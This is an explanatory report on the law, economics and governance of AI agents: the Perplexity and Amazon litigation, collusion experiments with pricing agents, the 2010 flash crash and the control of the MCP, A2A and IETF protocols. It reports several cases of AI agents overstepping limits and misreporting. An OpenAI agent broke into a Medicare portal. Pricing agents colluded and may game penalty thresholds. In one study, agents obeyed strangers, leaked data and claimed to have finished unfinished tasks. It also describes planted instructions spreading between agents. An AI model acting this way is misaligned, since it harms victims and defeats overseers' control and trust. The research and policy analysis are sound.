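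The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like negligence). *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) stresses that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. If a different assistant logged in from its maker's own servers, a court could well reach another result, although Alice would see no difference on her screen.

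Treating the assistant as a tool also raises the question of whether its user is liable. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what claims Amazon might now have against Perplexity's users. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with those users. So the permission that protected Perplexity under the hacking law may not protect Alice from a claim that she broke her contract with Amazon.

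Amazon soon invoked those terms. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

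Signed requests would remove that objection, but they would also make Muse much easier to block. An agent's maker therefore has little reason to adopt them unless websites offer something in return, such as a promise to serve agents that identify themselves. Perplexity argued that Amazon sued to suppress a product that undermines its advertising. Amazon replied to similar criticism by comparing agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. With better identification, Amazon would know exactly whose agent was visiting its site, but the two companies would still disagree about whether Amazon had to allow the visit.

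### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was internally running an AI agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, which was researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

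| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have been told | 92 |

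OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information or patient-level records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*) and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Three other government systems may also have been affected.

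Tokens and delegation would have made little difference here. The agent found a flaw that let it give the server instructions without an account or password, so it never asked for a permission that the portal could have narrowed or revoked. OpenAI ran the agent for its own purposes, so there was no chain of companies to trace responsibility through. The company's records eventually showed which agent was responsible, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

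The Australian government had no such records. If equipment outside the agent's control had signed everything leaving OpenAI's network, the portal's logs might have shown from the first day that the traffic came from the company. But someone in the government would still have had to notice the intrusion and check the logs.

Most of the delay came from OpenAI, which took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it. The report then went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. A shared format for incident reports, which Chan and colleagues include in their infrastructure, could help such a warning reach the right people. But the format wouldn't give a company much reason to report quickly, because prompt disclosure mainly helps the victim and embarrasses the company. A legal deadline with a penalty would provide a stronger reason, and the Australian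 government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

It is also unclear who pays for the investigation and repairs. OpenAI is easy to identify and has plenty of money, but a claim against it would still need a legal basis, such as proof that it failed to take reasonable care. A court in California may soon consider a related question. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

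## Can protocols stop collusion and chain failures among AI agents?

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had no permission to be there, but agents can also do harm when they are all identified, authorised and following the protocol. Suppose two airlines fly Alice's route to Los Angeles, and each lets an AI agent set its fares. If both agents find that fares stay high as long as neither cuts them, Alice pays more, even though an auditor would find only valid signatures and correct messages in the logs. Agents can also react to each other so quickly that a small disturbance spreads through a whole market before any person notices.

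### How sellers keep prices high without talking

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that each cost 1.00 to supply. If every seller considers only the current round, they all end up charging 1.33. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05.

| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Each rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| All charge 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
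| All charge 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.50, the rest 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Seller 1 gains 0.14 in the round when it cuts its price. If its rivals then cut their prices to 1.33 and seller 1 follows, it earns 0.12 less per round than before its first cut, so two rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain. A seller that expects retaliation will not cut its price, even though it hasn't spoken to anyone, which economists call tacit collusion.

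In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two simple programs could learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be in each situation, usually picks the best price and occasionally tries another. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price. Lee notes that economists still dispute some results of this kind, because programs that stop experimenting too early can get stuck at high prices without any strategy. Calvano's programs took very long to train, which made them impractical for most shops.

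The German petrol stations described earlier are the best evidence from a real market. In areas with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted the software, which suggests the increase came from the programs reacting to each other and not just from better demand forecasts.

### Language models need no training to do it

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents could not exchange messages.

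The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One included a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper comparing the two prompts would have no reason to think either was an antitrust risk.

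To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup on average. The effect is small, but it shows that such notes influence prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

Real competitors will often use different models, data and settings. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some of these differences weaken collusion. Two identical agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one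 learned to follow the larger one's price. Adding competitors also weakened collusion, with five identical agents charging only 3% more than the competitive price.

Lee's results are less reassuring about the number of sellers. Four agents running Anthropic's Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, and four running Google's Gemini captured 72%. DeepSeek agents captured 24%, and GPT agents captured none because they raised prices so far that they lost too many customers. Mixing the vendors did not reliably lower prices. Lee used the cheapest model from each company, so the ranking may not hold for better models.

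The way a company connects a model to the market can also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had agents sell identical products, for which competition normally drives prices close to cost. Agents that saw rivals' full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An auditor who checked only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

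### Instructions compared with penalties

A company could tell its agent not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares such an instruction with a system of monitoring and fines. In the paper's simulation, two firms decide each round how much of two products to make. They can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other so that both face little competition.

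Some agents had no rules against this. Others had a written prohibition in their prompts. For a third set, an ordinary program without an AI model checked the firms' public output for signs of coordination, such as simultaneous changes or heavy specialisation. A second program then applied published penalties, which began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then to temporary suspension from the market. Each round, agents received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover it.

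The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models and every pairing of them. They scored each run for collusion, from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition had almost no effect on average, but penalties reduced the score for every model and pairing. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. This fits the earlier calculation about fines, because detection was frequent and the penalty could take a whole round's profit.

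However, the researchers scored collusion using the same two measures that the system punished firms for, concentration and specialisation. An agent could improve its score by spreading its production across both products, whether or not customers got a better deal. The lower profits don't show that customers benefited, because fines may account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

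The simulated enforcer also had advantages that no competition authority has. It saw every firm's output immediately, its designers could calculate how the firms would behave if they competed, and no firm mounted a legal defence. A real authority rarely knows firms' costs well enough to make that calculation, and it is usually legal for a firm to specialise in what it makes cheaply. The experiment is better evidence of what a marketplace operator could do to its own sellers than of what a court could do.

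Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, avoids the scoring problem by measuring prices directly, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, DeepSeek agents averaged 0.57. A warning that the market was being monitored lowered this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with past overcharging lowered it to 0.08, although the agents were given no description of the penalty and saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller that priced at random around the old competitive level lowered prices the most, to below the competitive benchmark. Garra ran each version only seven times per prompt, with one model.

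Telling agents not to collude has had opposite effects in different experiments. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. In *Institutional AI*, the written prohibition raised GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score from 2.93 to 3.60. The studies used different markets and wording, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a regulator couldn't rely on an instruction whose effect varies this much. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have little reason to include such an instruction and that outsiders would struggle to check it.

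### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A seller that independently matches a rival's public price has not conspired with anyone. This distinction has a practical basis, since courts can order two managers to stop meeting but can't sensibly order an airline to set fares as if it had no competitors.

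This works fairly well while collusion usually requires people to talk, which leaves evidence such as emails and witnesses. Two pricing agents may leave no such evidence, and their owners may not even know what the agents have learned. A US Justice Department official has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", Fish and colleagues report. But a poor compliance programme doesn't prove that a company conspired.

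Recent legal changes mostly deal with software that competitors share. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department accused it of basing those recommendations on private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives this approach some support, because prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's price history. But any agent can collect that history from a public website.

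New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further for housing. It covers software that collects rents or lease terms from several landlords and recommends what to charge, whether or not the data is private. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on its recommendations count as colluding, so the state doesn't have to prove they talked to each other.

California's AB 325 applies to every industry but bans less. It took effect in January 2026, and a companion law raised the penalties, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* describes the law's target as a "common pricing algorithm", meaning technology that two or more people use to process a competitor's data and influence prices. Using one is illegal as part of a conspiracy or if somebody coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. According to a California Assembly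 analysis, an earlier draft would also have covered users who should have known about certain problems with the algorithm. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the final version may not ban much that wasn't already illegal.

AB 325's most useful change may be to what a plaintiff must show at the start of a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a plaintiff now needs to present facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but no longer has to rule out independent action. More cases could therefore reach the stage where a court orders companies to hand over evidence, which for an AI agent might include its prompts and notes.

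None of these changes clearly covers the two airlines on Alice's route. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that AB 325 doesn't affect companies that use their own pricing tools. If both airlines rented the same agent from one supplier, the agent might count as a common pricing algorithm, but somebody would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

Lawmakers could ban the outcome instead, but they would have to decide who is at fault. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents led prices up, while the DeepSeek and Claude agents charged slightly less and earned more. Penalizing whoever raised prices first would punish a firm that gained less than its followers. Penalizing everyone with high prices would require the authority to know the competitive price, and would also punish firms whose costs had gone up.

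### The flash crash of 2010

Fast trading programs have already caused a chain failure in a market with strict rules and identified traders. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in value, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

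Federal investigators traced much of it to an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This resale increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The 1986 internet collapse had a similar loop, in which computers responded to congestion by sending more packets.

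Other trading programs spread the fall in prices from futures in Chicago to shares in New York. Many firms' systems stopped trading because prices looked wrong, which left few buyers. Some sell orders then matched placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in healthy companies sold for a cent.

The Chicago exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds at 2:45 pm. Prices stopped falling, and buyers returned soon afterwards.

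The exchange disputed the investigators' account that the fund's order caused the crash, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing fake orders that day. But the programs that passed the contracts back and forth could cause a crash without being instructed to, because each was selling contracts to avoid holding them.

### Who built the safeguards

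US regulators responded with duties that exchanges and brokers had to turn into working systems.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. | Exchanges |
| Price bands | A share cannot trade too far from its average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5%. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. | Exchanges |
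| Pre-trade checks | Software blocks orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. | Brokers |

Market-wide halts date from the 1987 crash, but the fall in 2010 was not large enough to trigger them, so regulators approved lower thresholds. The exchanges jointly wrote the plan for price bands, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in 2012. The SEC wrote the rule on pre-trade checks itself. The rule requires brokers to control the checks directly, because some had let customers send orders to exchanges unchecked.

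The rule did not prevent the next serious accident. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to exchanges in 45 minutes and cost the company about $460 million. The SEC later used the rule to fine Knight $12 million for inadequate checks, but preventing the accident had depended on Knight building its software properly.

Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, which made some funds harder to price because the shares they held weren't trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and withdrew it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The American halts worked better in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times and the market reopened each time. China's first threshold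 was a 5% fall, which is easier to reach by accident than the American one.

### What happens when agents meet in groups

Shopping agents could create similar loops outside finance. Reid and colleagues imagine many of them comparing a few energy suppliers. One supplier cuts its price slightly and most of the agents switch to it. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, so those agents all move to the next cheapest, which raises its price too. The suppliers can't plan how much energy to buy, even though no agent has made a mistake.

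Researchers have begun to test groups of agents directly. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay. The best models came close to ideal choices when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. If Alice's agent had this bias, airlines would gain more from faster servers than from lower fares. A marketplace could reduce the problem by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them all at once.

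For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and memory and could run commands on a computer. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The study describes 11 cases, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

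Planted instructions can spread in the same way. An instruction can include a command for each agent that reads it to pass it on, and each company along the way may see only one slightly odd message. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Even honest agents with a shared format can misunderstand each other. In another example from the Australian report, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent arranges 18 crates for 3 July. A protocol can prevent this particular mistake by specifying units and date formats, but only if its designers think to include them.

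### Controls in the Australian report

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them. A company that runs all the agents can test them together and shut them down. When several companies' agents meet in a marketplace, each company controls only its own, so the marketplace operator has to set common rules and monitor the whole marketplace. On the open internet, there may be no operator to do this.

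To counter collusion, the report recommends that companies log their agents' messages and reasoning. A company usually profits when its agent colludes, so the marketplace operator would have to make logging compulsory. The operator should also look for matching price changes across sellers and suspend the agents involved. This could catch innocent sellers, since prices can also move together without collusion, as when airlines raise fares because fuel has become more expensive.

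To deal with chain failures, Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, and automatic limits or pauses when too many agents act alike. A delay of a few seconds would hardly bother Alice and would give other agents and the operator time to respond.

They also want the triggers that protect shared resources to be secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. *Institutional AI* instead publishes every rule and penalty. A seller that loses a day's business because of a secret trigger will want to know what it did wrong, so a marketplace could publish the rule and the right of appeal while keeping the exact threshold secret.

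### Market design and outside authority

The main argument for leaving this to market operators is speed. The five-second pause in Chicago worked because software was ready to act, and no official could have phoned the exchange in time. Operators can also make collusion harder, for example by showing sellers less about each other's prices, or by ranking cheaper sellers higher so that a price cut pays off immediately. In Garra's simulation, adding one seller reduced collusion more than either the warning or the penalty did.

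But an operator that takes a percentage of every sale may not mind higher prices, and it sees only its own market. In 2010, trades were spread across about a dozen exchanges with separate records, and investigators needed almost five months to explain events that had lasted less than an hour. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a joint record of all orders, which took them about a decade. Even the regulator could see the whole market only after it had compelled others to report to it, and no single exchange had the power to do that.

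*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) argues for public oversight by comparing agents to ships, which broadcast their positions and follow international rules for avoiding collisions. The comparison supports a duty to report but is little help in stopping a failure that takes seconds. In its *New Memo* (September 2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for both automatic containment and incident reporting, with liability and insurance to encourage careful behaviour.

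The stock market's division of labour seems the better model. An authority can impose duties on every operator, and the operators build the mechanisms that slow or halt trading. But this model depends on exchanges. If Alice's agent contacts the airline's agent directly over A2A, their messages don't pass through a marketplace that could delay them or compare them with thousands of others. A payment network could refuse suspicious purchases, but it would have data only on the fares people paid, not on the lower fares that nobody offered.

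## Who should control the protocols that AI agents use?

Alice's agent and the airline's agent both follow A2A, even with no marketplace between them. Whoever can change A2A or MCP can therefore change how many agents behave, without passing a law or owning any of the agents. A new version might require signed requests or drop a field that a competitor's product depends on. The people who make these decisions got their positions in different ways, and some are much easier to remove than others.

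### Ten volunteers and a lottery

Anyone may join an IETF working group, but the Internet Engineering Steering Group approves the finished standards. The Internet Architecture Board looks after long-term direction. A nominating committee fills the seats on both, mostly for two-year terms. The committee's ten voting members serve for one year and are chosen by lottery from ordinary participants who volunteer.

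A volunteer can qualify by attending three of the past five IETF meetings. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and announce in advance which future events, such as state lottery draws, will supply the random numbers. Once the results are in, anyone can run the same calculation and get the same ten names, so the organisers can't secretly choose the members themselves. No company may have more than two of the ten seats. If one company employed 40% of the volunteers, a plain draw would give it four seats on average, but this rule limits it to two.

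Participants can also remove a leader early. If 20 people who meet the attendance test sign a petition, a second lottery fills a recall committee, which can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority.

The IETF is less open in practice than these rules suggest. Bucknall and colleagues collect the main criticisms. A handful of the companies that pay engineers to take part employ the people who proposed many of the key protocols. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics also describe "confrontational working practices" that shut out non-profit organisations. The lottery doesn't help a consumer group that can't spare anyone for three meetings in under two years.

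### Lifetime maintainers and eight paying members

Since July 2025, anyone has been able to submit proposals for MCP under a formal procedure (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Six core maintainers decide on its technical direction, but two lead maintainers have the final say. The Model Context Protocol governance page also calls the lead maintainers' role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title common in open-source software. Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic, became the second lead maintainer in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

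The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which houses MCP and A2A, works differently because companies buy their place in it. Its charter allows at most eight platinum members, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the foundation launched. It still lists platinum membership at $350,000 but marks it "Not Available".

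| | IETF | MCP | AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Steering group and architecture board | Two lead maintainers | Governing board |
| **Who chooses them** | A committee picked by lottery | Project founders hold the role, with rules for succession | Eight companies appoint one person each, and all gold members share one seat |
| **How long they serve** | Usually two years | For life | No time limit on the eight companies' seats |
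| **How the community can remove them** | Petition and recall committee | No procedure | No procedure |

At the launch, a gold membership cost at least $200,000, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's fee table. Huawei and JPMorgan Chase were among 18 companies that joined at this level in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The cheaper silver and associate levels come with no board seat. Each platinum member has one seat on the technical committee that reviews new projects. Anyone can watch recordings of the committee's meetings, but platinum members also chair all seven working groups that the Agentic AI Foundation has described.

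For AAIF's first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new policies, new projects or more platinum places. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the companies with this power are Anthropic, Block and OpenAI.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the project's new home as neutral and free from "single-vendor constraints". This is fair in that Google no longer controls A2A alone, but eight vendors can also share an interest. They might all prefer a version of A2A that lowers the cost of running agents to one that makes it easier to sue the vendors.

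AAIF doesn't write MCP, and MCP's governance has no seats reserved for companies, but their leadership overlaps. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs AAIF's technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both that committee and the board. Everyone in MCP's leadership currently works for one of the eight companies.

When AAIF launched, a member of a W3C mailing list called it a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied on the same list that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. He is right about the fees, but the limit of eight and the veto are more unusual. Bucknall and colleagues found neither in the two other Linux Foundation funds they examined. One of these, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gives its silver members up to three board seats and lists neutrality among its values.

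### Does fast growth justify concentrated control?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project keeps its core group small to preserve a "coherent technical vision while the project scales", according to its rules for contributors. The project has also chosen speed in its procedures. It allows five days for comment on proposed changes to its governance, because the drafters considered 30 days excessive, according to a copy of the MCP proposal.

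There is a case for giving control to a small group. The OSI committees showed the problems that can arise when every delegation gets a say. A few people who agree with each other can also drop a bad design before too many servers depend on it. Security fixes spread slowly when adoption is voluntary, so a small group that can put them in the specification might make agents safer. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this is plausible.

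But the argument shows only that a few people should decide, and has little bearing on whether anyone should be able to remove them. PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, also has a lead maintainer for life, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can dismiss him. By contrast, MCP's lead maintainers can directly appoint core maintainers and remove them, according to the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, and only lead maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules. A promise to open up once growth slows would therefore depend on MCP's two lead maintainers.

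Bucknall and colleagues worry that lead maintainers could favour their employer's models, block a feature that helps a competitor or decline a security measure that doesn't suit the company. They do not allege that anyone has abused this power.

Unhappy contributors can copy the open-source code and start a rival project. This possibility restrains many open-source leaders, but it is a weak check here because most of the companies that could make a rival succeed already support MCP through AAIF. It is also a check that only contributors can use. Alice and the airline's customer service department have never contributed to MCP, but both have to accept how it works.

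### A show of hands in Vienna

The obvious alternative is to move the work to the IETF, which was the aim of the July 2026 meeting in Vienna. Krishnan (2026) requested the meeting in *Agent Communication Protocols* and proposed that a working group write a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, and a framework showing how existing standards for login, discovery and transport fit together. Eight of the nine proponents came from Cisco, Huawei, Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile, none of which is a platinum member of AAIF. Companies without a seat in one body have good reason to prefer another, but that doesn't make their proposal wrong.

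The IETF's draft minutes record eight non-binding shows of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
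| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees backed the charter by three to one but rejected the scope written in it by more than three to one. If roughly the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them backed the charter and rejected its scope. One proponent pointed out that people can confuse "is it correct?" with "is it complete?", and many probably wanted to form a group first and improve the charter later.

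The last two answers are more worrying for an organisation that values running code, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything. OSI also had plenty of documents, but its protocols lost out to TCP/IP.

Supporters argued that dozens of agent frameworks each move data in their own way, so developers keep writing custom code to connect them. They also argued that existing protocols handle interruptions badly. If Alice tells her agent to stop during a large file transfer, her command should be delivered ahead of the rest of the file, even when text, speech and data travel separately.

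Sceptics asked what gap a new session layer would fill. A2A already lets agents that share a goal label their messages with a common context number. MCP was about to remove sessions from its protocol, so it was unclear how a new session layer would help. Richard Barnes thought that managing sessions looked like a problem for applications, and noted that none of the protocols for web pages, email or domain names can pause and resume. Another participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild working systems on top of an IETF protocol. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, answered a related point by arguing that MCP's struggle with sessions was evidence that somebody needed to design them properly.

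Several people looked for a smaller task. Ted Hardie suggested a protocol for passing context between parties that don't fully trust each other, such as Alice's agent and a booking agent. Brian Trammell wanted the minimum set of functions that agents need and ordinary programs lack. Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass such complicated permissions around safely, and preferred to wait until somebody had.

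The IETF could not have imposed the result anyway. The chairs' slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (IETF, 2026), state that the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. Someone from MCP proposed a change to the draft charter, and one proponent took this as a sign of goodwill.

The chairs sent the charter back to a mailing list for revision, and narrower efforts followed. In August the IETF asked for comments on a proposed group that would help agents find each other. The draft charter in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covers how to learn what kind of agent something is and how to contact it, but leaves out stable identifiers and ways to judge whether to trust an agent. The proposed group was to submit a protocol in December 2027. MCP spread in much less time, so a lot could happen before then. In November the IETF discussed a separate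 group on audits, and the agenda listed the Vienna proposal as related work.

The MCP project also narrowed its goals. According to Lane's *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (2026), the project's working group on agents became an interest group on 16 October.

### Refusing to design wiretaps

Long before AI agents, IETF engineers had to decide how far their authority went. In 1999, engineers designing protocols for internet phone calls asked whether to build in wiretapping. A 1994 US law already required phone companies to make their networks tappable. After a long argument on a mailing list and at a general meeting, the IETF's two senior boards published RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), under which the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

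The RFC takes no moral position on wiretapping. It argues that IETF standards apply everywhere while wiretap laws vary by country, and that a hidden way into a system makes it more complex and less secure. It also argues that police could already intercept unencrypted traffic with existing equipment. It adds that companies that did build interception features should publish the designs so that experts could look for flaws.

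Later events support the point about security. In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Twenty years later, Chinese hackers reached systems that American phone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

The case against the policy is that legislatures had approved wiretaps under warrant, and nobody had elected the IETF to make them harder. The policy didn't stop wiretaps, however. Other standards bodies wrote specifications for them, and in 2005 US regulators extended the 1994 law to many internet phone services. By declining this work, IETF engineers left governments free to give it to others and had less influence over how safely it was done.

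### Treating mass surveillance as an attack

RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014), went further by telling designers to make widespread surveillance harder where they can, and to be ready to explain how they considered it. Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote it as the IETF's response to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of how much internet traffic American and British intelligence agencies were collecting, and it won the IETF's consensus.

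"Attack" here is a technical term for anything that interferes, without people's agreement, with how they intend to communicate, whatever the motive. A protocol can't distinguish between a spy agency, a criminal and an advertiser copying Alice's messages, so a design that stops one of them tends to stop all three.

This policy caused problems for people who had done nothing wrong. Older versions of TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, could let anyone holding a server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic. Some banks relied on this to look for fraud and faults inside their own networks. When the IETF removed this capability from TLS 1.3, the banks' representatives asked to keep it, and the working group refused. ETSI, a European standards body, then published a variant that restored it.

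Critics can fairly say that engineers made a political choice and called it a technical one. Classifying a technique as an attack may be engineering, but the engineers also decided that surveillance should be more expensive for every government. But much of the surveillance that Snowden revealed targeted foreigners, who cannot vote in the country watching them. No single legislature could represent them all, so the democratic objection to the engineers' choice is weaker here than it is for domestic wiretaps with a warrant.

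The policy also protects Alice only from people between her and the service she uses. The company that runs the service still reads everything she sends it. If her agent and the airline's agent exchange encrypted messages, her internet provider can't read them, but the companies that run the two agents can.

Scholars of the European Union distinguish three reasons people might accept a decision: they had a say in it, the process was open and accountable, or the result served them well. Nottingham applies these to the IETF in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023). Anyone can take part, participants can appeal decisions at several levels, and the IETF's record of successful standards is perhaps its strongest claim to legitimacy. He concedes that the cost and difficulty of taking part favour large companies, and advises IETF engineers to stick to technical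 effects when they speak to outsiders.

MCP is reasonably open, because anyone can read its code and proposals. The main case for it is that it works and people use it. That may be enough for a format that carries flight searches, but it would be a weak basis for deciding, say, whether every agent must reveal whom it works for.

### What open standards cannot do

Even a perfectly representative standards body might not prevent a few companies from controlling how people use its protocols. Nottingham makes this argument in RFC 9518, which presents his own view and not an IETF consensus. He defines centralization as the ability of one party, or a small group, to exclusively watch, control or charge for some function of the internet. He argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid this but are not sufficient, because the causes are often economic or legal.

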